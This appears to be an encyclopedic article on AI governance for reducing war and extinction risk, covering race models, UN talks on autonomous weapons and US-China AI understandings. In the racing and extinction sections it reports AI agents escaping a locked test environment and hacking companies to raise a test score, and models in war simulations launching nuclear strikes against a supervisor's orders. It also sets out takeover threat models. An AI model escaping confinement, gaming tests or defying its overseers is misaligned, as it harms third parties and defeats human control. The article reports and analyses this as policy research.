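# AI governance as a means of reducing war and existential risk

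## How AI could lead to war or extinction, and what governance can change

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, technical standards and institutions that governments and companies use to guide how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns everyday harms such as fraud, biased decisions and loss of privacy. A smaller part aims to reduce two larger dangers. AI could make wars more likely, faster or harder to stop, and it could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

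The concern covers military software and civilian products. Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, pick targets and fly drones. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They sell these models to customers including armed forces. Several of these companies hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most human intellectual work, and then superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

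### The routes to harm

Racing makes most of the other routes more likely. A developer that spends extra months testing a system loses those months to any rival that skips the tests. The first safety policy of Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research centre. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. One executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is good evidence that competition can weaken safety commitments, but it does not show how much safety work the company then cut, if any. By July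 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework able to slow development. They wrote that no single laboratory could slow down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

AI does not need to be very advanced to speed up escalation. Commanders already use decision-support software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions. In a review for the Global Challenges Foundation, Garcia (2026) describes how one side's speed pushes the other to match it, until leaders may approve a response before they understand what has happened. This matters most in nuclear command. AI in early-warning systems could raise false alarms, and a state that doubts that its missiles would survive a first strike has a reason to launch them early.

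Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2024 study in which five language models played the leaders of rival nations. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, although peaceful moves were more common. In a later study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These simulations are limited evidence, because a chatbot playing a head of state is very different from a targeting aid used by an officer, and they do not measure how often real crises would go wrong.

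Armies can also delegate the use of force to machines. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The law of war requires attackers to tell soldiers from civilians and to keep harm proportionate, which takes judgement about context. When a machine gets this wrong, it is unclear who is responsible. Such weapons may also make it easier to start a fight. Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that AI widens the psychological and moral distance between the people who use force and the people they use it against.

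A sudden shift of power could cause a war even if no weapon malfunctions. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage only if it arrived as a leap, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, and could defeat nuclear retaliation. A nuclear-armed rival that expected both would see a project to build it as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished. If AI instead spreads through economies slowly, as industrial machinery did, this sudden shift would not occur. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts disagree over whether the race itself or the ambiguous period before AGI is riskier.

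Misuse means people use a working system to cause harm. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks as examples. Loss of control means a system acts in ways its developers and operators can neither direct nor stop. In the July 2026 petition that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories feared that automated AI research could make AI too capable for anyone to understand or control. That same month, Axios reported, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

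Escalation and delegated force are mainly risks of war, while loss of control and extreme misuse, such as an engineered pandemic, are mainly existential risks. Nuclear war, which AI could help start, is both. Racing also contributes to both, because a state that fears military defeat has the strongest motive to deploy a system it does not understand. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled a superintelligence could gain so much power at home that democracy would not survive, even without a war or loss of control.

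### The case against extinction

Sceptics accept many of these risks but doubt that AI will cause extinction. Kritski and Almeida call the idea of machines deciding to exterminate humanity a fantasy, and think the danger lies in what people do with AI, above all in war. They give little argument for this view. A fuller objection is that extinction requires four steps: someone has to build AI far more capable than people, it has to pursue ends that nobody intended, its makers have to miss this or fail to correct it, and it then has to overpower people everywhere despite their resistance. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6%. Sceptics can also point out that leading systems still fail at some simple tasks while they master hard ones, although that argument gets weaker as the systems improve. Attention is also limited, and Fujimoto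 and Benz, who take the catastrophic risks seriously, still worry that research on superintelligence neglects the military systems now entering service.

The usual reply is that the steps are not independent, since a system able to overpower everyone would also be good at hiding its faults, and that 6% is a large risk to take on everyone's behalf. Many specialists give similar estimates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys covering more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome; median estimates for extinction are around 5%. Such surveys record opinion, and nobody has a track record of forecasting an event of this kind. OpenAI's escaped agents are better evidence, but only that AI systems can break out of confinement to pursue a goal in a way nobody wanted. They don't show whether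 a system could take the last step and overpower everyone.

### Dual use and training compute

A dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes, and AI is dual-use to an unusual degree. Software that finds a face in a crowd can also find a target, and a model that summarises contracts can summarise intercepted messages. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote one of the first chatbots in 1966, warned that armies would adapt civilian advances, and private companies now build most of what armed forces later adopt. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with nuclear weapons. Governments led the development of those weapons, which need large physical plants and changed over decades. Companies lead AI development, and their digital products can change while diplomats are still negotiating about the previous version.

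Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they expect a superintelligence project to be distinct from civilian AI and therefore easier to regulate separately. That looks doubtful, because the companies closest to building superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding agents, and they use the same sort of chips for both.

Regulators can measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of word fragments in its training text. A model with 100 billion such values and 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins and because very large totals require thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It tracks capability only roughly,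 because better methods get more out of the same number of operations and developers now gain much of their improvement from techniques they apply after the initial training. Regulators also can't tell from the figure whether the model's buyer is a hospital or an air force.

### A race between two states

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the incentive to race. Two states are developing powerful AI, and each can be careful or race. Winning is worth 100, losing 20 and disaster 0. If both are careful, there is a 5% chance of disaster and otherwise each is equally likely to win, so each can expect 0.95 × 60 = 57. If only one races, it wins unless there is a disaster, which has a 30% chance, so it can expect 70 and its rival 14. If both race, they are again equally likely to win, but the chance of disaster is 50%, so each can expect 30.

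| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 57, B 57 | A 14, B 70 |
| **A races** | A 70, B 14 | A 30, B 30 |

State A does better by racing whether B is careful (70 rather than 57) or races (30 rather than 14), so racing is A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 30 each, although each would get 57 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people usually describe the AI race.

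Suppose the two agree to be careful, and each will race if it catches the other cheating. B's threat is believable because, once A is racing, B gets 30 by racing too and only 14 by staying careful. If the chance of detection is *d*, a cheat can expect 70(1 − *d*) + 30*d*, or 70 − 40*d*, so being careful is the better choice when *d* exceeds 32.5%. Checking therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but it must be quick. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains a similar race model in which the first state to break an agreement has roughly an even chance of winning if its rival finds out at once, and a much better chance if it has time to build a lead.

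How bad the states believe the disaster would be matters at least as much. If both value it at −100 instead of 0, care brings 52 and racing 40 against a careful rival, while care brings −16 and racing −20 against a racing one. Care is then the better choice whatever the rival does, even without a treaty or an inspector. If both value the disaster between −52 and −80, each wants to be careful if the other is and to race if the other races. Mutual care and mutual racing are then both stable, and which one the states reach depends on trust.

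Scholars disagree about which of these situations the real race resembles. Katzke and Futerman think it is the trust problem, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence could defeat a great power's army must also believe that losing control of it would be fatal to its owner. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research institute RAND, gives a general condition for when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Let *A* be the value of getting AGI first, *B* the value of getting it second, *x* the chance that a careful country still beats a racing one, and *c* the cost that a riskier AGI imposes on both. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. When it is smaller, it is stable for both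 countries to be careful, but also for both to race, because in this model a single racer imposes the whole cost and a country saves nothing by being careful alone.

Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. In their model of two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, a mutual pause becomes stable once each state considers catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. For a state to pause while its rival races, that ratio has to reach about 8.9. Between these thresholds, diplomacy could determine whether the states pause or race. The thresholds are more useful for understanding how the incentives work than as measurements, because the 15% rests on the opinion surveys and two of the paper's contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

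### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the basis for much of this work. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is low, differences in safety level affect who wins more than differences in capability do.

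The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing only its own choice. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that fraction is 1 or more. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the enmity *e* between the two teams were halved, both would take full precautions.

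The invented game fits this scheme. Only the relative gaps between the three payoffs matter, so winning at 100, losing at 20 and disaster at 0 give an enmity of 0.8, and moving disaster down to −100 cuts it to 0.4. Dreading disaster more therefore has the same effect in the model as caring less about who wins. Armstrong and colleagues leave out the response to cheating, because their teams choose only once and cannot react.

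That omission bears on their most surprising result, that information makes the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners to stay in front. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualify this by showing that states compete less when they learn they are far apart. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, go further by modelling two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk can grow as the gap widens. Only racing is stable when the hazard is low, and only restraint is stable when it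 is high. At intermediate levels, either can last. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can pull ahead before anyone responds. Governance therefore mostly needs ways to detect broken agreements promptly, which helps to prevent a race, although inspectors can hardly do this without also learning something about how strong each side is, which may encourage one.

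All these models simplify heavily. Most treat a country as a single decision-maker, although presidents face elections and companies lobby. They usually assume two players who are equally strong and agree about the odds. When states are unequal, Roussel and colleagues find cases in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, the laggard instead holds back until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak. Abraham and colleagues find that repeated interaction supports cooperation when careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Their game ends when AGI arrives, so threats of later punishment become less effective as it approaches.

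A race for superintelligence may have a single prize, but military competition in drones, targeting software and early warning has no end point, and its main danger is an error in a crisis.

### What institutions can do

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 proposals for new bodies into seven types by function: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and setting norms, coordinating national policies, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, carrying out joint research, and distributing benefits. The relevance of each function to the risks discussed here depends on which part of the problem it can change.

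Setting norms changes what each side expects of the other. That can be enough when the problem is trust, but it achieves little while racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Sharing information can help governments agree on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, and in the invented game, that judgment determines whether they race or take care. People usually cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the model, but it followed almost two decades of international assessments, and AI researchers agree much less about the risks. Sharing information through hotlines and advance notice of exercises also helps prevent escalation by reducing misunderstandings, without requiring anyone to give up weapons.

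Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before training or releasing a powerful model. This makes racing illegal for companies within one country's jurisdiction, but it doesn't restrain foreign rivals, and a government that is itself racing may grant licences freely. Inspection raises *d*, the chance of detection in the example.

Joint ownership changes the prize for finishing first. If the two invented states shared the gains equally whoever won, each would receive 60 from any safe outcome. Racing against a careful partner would then yield 42 instead of 57, and care would be the better choice even if disaster were again valued at 0. The difficulty is making a promise to share that the winner will keep. Banning a technology removes the prize altogether if everyone obeys. A state that doubts others will obey faces the same calculation as before, and a ban without inspection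 leaves *d* close to zero.

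## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The rules on particular weapons are in protocols that the parties accept separately. These cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, and their presence is the main reason for regulating AI weapons under the CCW.

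### How the talks work

The parties took up the subject in 2013. Experts met informally for three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). Despite its name, the group is mostly made up of government delegations, who go through a draft paragraph by paragraph. In 2023 the parties told it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The mandate deliberately left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or just a declaration. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as delegations changed their positions. He told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the group had 30 days of formal meetings in three years, according to a machine transcript,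 the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Consensus means that a proposal passes only if no party objects. Military powers stay in the talks partly because nobody can outvote them there, but any party can also block decisions on procedure. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* describes how the parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes because states had accepted its president only on the understanding that the meeting would be short. The parties have not banned a new type of weapon since blinding lasers in 1995, though they agreed a protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions in 2003. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian retelling of an article in The Guardian, therefore slightly overstates the case when it reports that the Convention has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years.

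### Prohibit some weapons, restrict the rest

Most states that want new rules favour a two-tier approach. It would prohibit the autonomous weapons that nobody could use acceptably and restrict all the others so that people stay in control of them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, proposed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

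In a hypothetical case, an officer launches a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. It searches a square of desert ten kilometres across for half an hour, looking for signals from air-defence radars. It dives on the first radar it recognises, without anyone approving the strike.

The first question is whether this counts as an autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) gives a definition close to the usual one, and in September 2026 the chair stated how the group understood its final version, according to a United Nations transcript. The definition covers systems based on what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended. A munition that operators normally steer by hand can therefore qualify if it can also find and attack targets on its own. An attack seems to fall outside the definition if its planners have themselves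 chosen a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation. An instruction to hit any radar in the square is not specific enough, because the munition still selects which radar to hit.

The radar hunter would pass the ICRC's prohibitions as long as its user could foresee what it would do. The restrictions would then apply. The army would have to test the munition in realistic and varied conditions, and the officer would have to understand it well enough to judge whether it suited that desert on that day. If the square contained a civilian airport whose radar gave off similar signals, the officer would have to narrow the search or choose another weapon. Other versions of the munition would fare differently:

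| What the munition looks for | Under the ICRC's proposals | Under the text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Air-defence radars | Allowed, with testing and human control | Allowed, with human judgement and control |
| Buses carrying troops | Not allowed, because a bus is not military by nature | Allowed if the user can comply with humanitarian law |
| People carrying rifles | Prohibited | Allowed if the user can comply with humanitarian law |
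| Whatever it learns in flight to treat as hostile | Prohibited if the user cannot foresee its effects | Not allowed if it cannot comply with humanitarian law |

The ICRC excludes buses because a bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren by the afternoon. It finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not risk killing civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects police forces and armed groups to get hold of such weapons.

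The restrictions are based on the principle of meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand a use of force well enough, and have enough authority over it, to direct it and answer for it. Approving each strike is not sufficient, because an officer with ten seconds to accept a computer's suggestion has little control. Nor is it always necessary, since an officer who knows the munition, the desert where it will be used and the time limit may have a good deal of control without it. Delegations have argued over the wording because control is a matter of degree. In March 2026 the United States opposed the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care". The September text refers to both control and human judgement. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it sets no new legal standard and does not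 require constant direct control.

### The votes in New York

Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and no state has a veto. The committee has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons each year since 2023:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General |
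| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York, open to all states |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the Geneva text, with a view to later negotiations |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

The figures for 2023 come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Those for 2024 and 2025 come from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and those for 2026 come from The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The full Assembly votes again later, and its totals differ because different delegations attend. It recorded 152 votes in favour in 2023 and 166 in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons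 Resolution at the UNGA*.

Support has stayed level while the resolutions have become more demanding. The United States voted for the mild 2023 resolution but joined Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea in voting against the 2026 one. China abstained. India opposed the first resolution but was not among the five opponents in 2026. These votes are not binding, and a state with no arms industry has the same vote as one that builds thousands of drones.

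### The text of September 2026

Support for negotiations also grew in Geneva. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number of states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026. By September it was 76, including 70 of the Convention's parties, a majority of them, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

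The group adopted its final text by consensus at the end of that session. The text contains the definition, a statement that humanitarian law applies, the requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and provisions on accountability. It also separates systems that states should prohibit from those they should regulate. Agreeing on a definition was progress after more than ten years without one, and the American delegation praised it in particular.

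The text lost much of its detail on the last day. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. They removed the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable, and a provision that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch reported that the revised text also omitted references to design and development, ethics, and the ability to explain and trace what a weapon did. Brazil complained that the text no longer recognised the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

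These deletions matter for the loitering munition. Under the July draft, its makers would have had to show that it recognised radars reliably and recorded why it attacked. Under the adopted text, the army must still exercise control and judgement, but has more freedom to decide what evidence is enough. Each state would also carry out its own legal reviews.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The Convention's parties hold a review conference every five years. At the seventh, from 16 to 21 November 2026, they had to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed to start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The ICRC and campaigners wanted binding rules within a year. Human Rights Watch argued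 in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that more discussion without a deadline would let the weapons spread while diplomats stalled.

Russia stopped the conference on its first morning by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Without an agreed agenda, delegations spent much of the week in closed informal meetings. Russia also demanded changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Delegates were still negotiating on Friday night.

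Russia said that existing law is enough. Campaigners suspected that it also wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. Its delegates had told the September meeting that states still needed to work out how the existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as also preferring a non-binding agreement. France's position is less clear, because it had said in September that it could accept a negotiating mandate, and at the conference it promoted a mixture of binding and non-binding rules.

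A compromise draft would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol" that mainly set out how existing law applies, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. One diplomat said only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, thought others were hiding behind Russia and that "nobody's innocent". Both could be right, since a state that dislikes a proposal need not object if another is certain to.

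The parties gave the expert group two years, until 2028, to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group must also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol, A News reported. The instrument may therefore impose no legal obligations. The conference's president said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

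The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the group must now write an instrument rather than just a list of elements. But the countries that cut the September text can cut this one under the same rule.

### Arguments about a treaty

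Russia's delegate argued in September that humanitarian law already covers these weapons in full and that each state should decide how its people control them. Much of this is correct. An army that launches a weapon it cannot direct at a military target breaks the law whether or not the weapon contains a computer. But the law places duties on people and states, and was written for people who choose their targets. It does not settle how much an officer must know about a munition's software, or who answers for a mistake that no one could foresee. ThePrint reported that In den Bosch described this dispute over accountability in March. Austria warned that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way.

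The ban on blinding lasers is a useful precedent, because states adopted it even though the law already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would likewise add to existing law, which contains no such ban. Russia's argument works better against a protocol that only restates the law, which is roughly what the compromise draft offered.

A ban would also be hard to verify. The difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting, which an army could change after an inspector left. Türkiye has insisted that nothing in the September text requires states to share source code or training data. Investigators would mostly have to work from wreckage, witnesses and any records they could obtain, so they would find violations only after an attack. The deleted traceability requirement would have helped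 them.

However, many rules of war have survived without inspectors, including the protocol on blinding lasers. How much checking a rule needs depends on how much a state can gain by cheating, as in the hypothetical race between two states. An army that secretly keeps drones that hunt people gains something, but probably not enough to win a war against an equally strong opponent, so weak checking might be enough for a ban on these drones. It would not be enough for a rule against autonomy in air defence or drone combat, where a side that waits for human approval could lose the battle and jamming can cut the link to the operator.

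Some governments think that autonomy could spare civilians. Russia told the September meeting that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and India warned against stigmatising new technology. The argument is plausible because a machine doesn't panic or take revenge, and it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, since nobody dies if the enemy shoots it down. But a precise weapon can still hit the wrong target, and a software fault will recur in every copy. There is little public evidence either way. According to A News, the available information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

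A weapon that kills fewer civilians per strike could still kill more in total if armies used it more often. Suppose, for illustration, that autonomy reduced civilian deaths per strike by 40%, and its low cost led an army to carry out twice as many strikes. Total civilian deaths would rise by 20%, since 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Studies that measured only accuracy would not detect this effect. The possible benefit to civilians is a reason to permit some autonomous weapons, as the two-tier approach does, but a weak reason to oppose testing requirements, because an army would need testing to find out whether the benefit exists.

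### Fewer wars or less cruel ones

Stop Killer Robots reported that the General Assembly's 2025 resolution warned of an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. The Convention is poorly suited to those dangers because it exists to limit suffering once a war has begun. In September the group also narrowed its text from international law in general to humanitarian law, which leaves out the law on when states may use force.

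Even the ICRC's stricter rules would allow autonomous attacks on missiles, military radars and warships. Such attacks are relatively unlikely to kill civilians, but in a crisis between nuclear-armed states they are among the most likely to start a war. If a loitering munition drifted across a border and hit an early-warning radar, the radar's owner might mistake it for the start of a nuclear strike. Rules to reduce that danger would keep autonomous weapons away from nuclear forces and disputed borders in peacetime, and would set up a hotline for reporting accidents. Humanitarian lawyers have less reason to ask for these rules because they would protect few civilians directly.

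A treaty could still reduce the risk of war a little. Human control slows down an exchange of fire and gives commanders a chance to stop it. A ban on weapons that target people would make those weapons harder for armed groups to buy. In September the United States suggested a confidence-building measure that could start without a treaty, in which states would voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. A treaty would probably have little effect on governments' willingness to fight, because remotely piloted drones already let them attack without risking their own soldiers.

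Human Rights Watch quotes its deputy crisis director on the "existential dangers" of autonomous weapons. A treaty under this Convention would do very little about existential risk in the strict sense of human extinction. It would cover conventional weapons, so it would leave out nuclear command, and it would not limit the training of powerful AI models. Software that recommends targets to an officer also falls outside the definition, as long as the officer really decides. The deleted provision on reviewing targets came closest to covering such software.

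### Leaving the consensus forum

Countries that want a treaty could pursue one without waiting for Russia. Article 8 of the Convention lets a majority of parties call a conference, open to all states, on a new protocol (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Panama raised this option in September, and the 70 parties that support negotiations are already a majority of the 128. But Russia may still be able to veto a protocol, because Article 8 requires the conference to adopt it in the same manner as the Convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Supporters could also ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote, or hold their own conference.

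Canada took that last course with landmines. In 1996 the Convention's parties tightened the rules on anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the Convention, and they finished it within a year. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. Even so, the treaty's members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, the legal trade almost ended, and the United States hardly used such mines for three decades. States negotiated a ban on cluster munitions the same way in 2008.

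The landmine treaty also shows the limits of this approach. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine on a huge scale, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A ban that a hostile neighbour has not accepted is hard to keep when war seems likely. Mines were also an old weapon of modest value that armies could count and blow up, whereas autonomy is becoming more valuable and much of it is software. Singapore told the September meeting that a treaty without the most capable states would hardly be effective, and South Korea, India and South Africa warned against splitting the talks between forums.

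Singapore's objection is strongest against a treaty covering all autonomous weapons. A narrower ban on those that target people would have a better chance outside the Convention. An anti-personnel mine is a crude weapon of this type, since a person's presence or contact sets it off, and the ICRC's proposed ban uses almost the same words as the landmine treaty. Countries that joined the ban could refuse to make or sell such weapons or supply parts for them, and could keep them from their own police, but this would not restrain the United States, Russia or China in a war with one another.

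If supporters left now, they would give up two years of talks in which the United States has agreed to take part. They would lose less by openly preparing a conference for 2028. Russia told the September meeting that discussing the subject in any other forum would be counterproductive, and the United States also wants to keep it within the Convention. A credible plan to leave is therefore one of the few means of pressure the majority has.

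## US-China understandings on human control of military AI

The Geneva talks need the consent of 128 countries. The United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, can make arrangements with each other much faster. Since 2024 their presidents have made several promises about AI and the use of force. None is legally binding or gives either side a way to check that the other is keeping its word.

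### Promises in Lima and Washington

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment on nuclear weapons in 2022, but China had not. The commitment covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the warnings and advice on which a leader would base it.

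Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took up AI more broadly at a summit in Washington in September 2026. They set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The dialogue is officially called the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so the talks are not limited to systems far more capable than people. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

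China's account of the summit added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Trump told reporters that the United States led by at least a year, would not slow down and would not open up its technology to China. In a speech on 10 November, however, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Countries can share some testing methods without revealing how their models work, but a useful test of whether a model can write a cyberweapon also reveals something about how to build one.

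### Different accounts of Shenzhen

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account does not go that far:

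| Source | Date | Content on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese account of the meeting | 19 November | Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control |
| Declaration by China, Russia and the United States | 19 November | None |
| Bessent's interview | 20 November | People involved in military decisions, and no autonomous AI in major military actions |
| Trump's press conference | 20 November | "Joint guardrails", without details |

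Xi's sentence, which Global Times (2026) reproduced from the state news agency Xinhua, concerns AI in general and does not mention armed forces. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Xi had used almost the same words in Washington two months earlier. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry also said that Trump called for cooperation on AI, but it described no specific mechanism. China may have privately agreed to a military rule and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have interpreted a general remark as a military one. Either way, the evidence for this promise is weaker than for the one in Lima, which both governments published.

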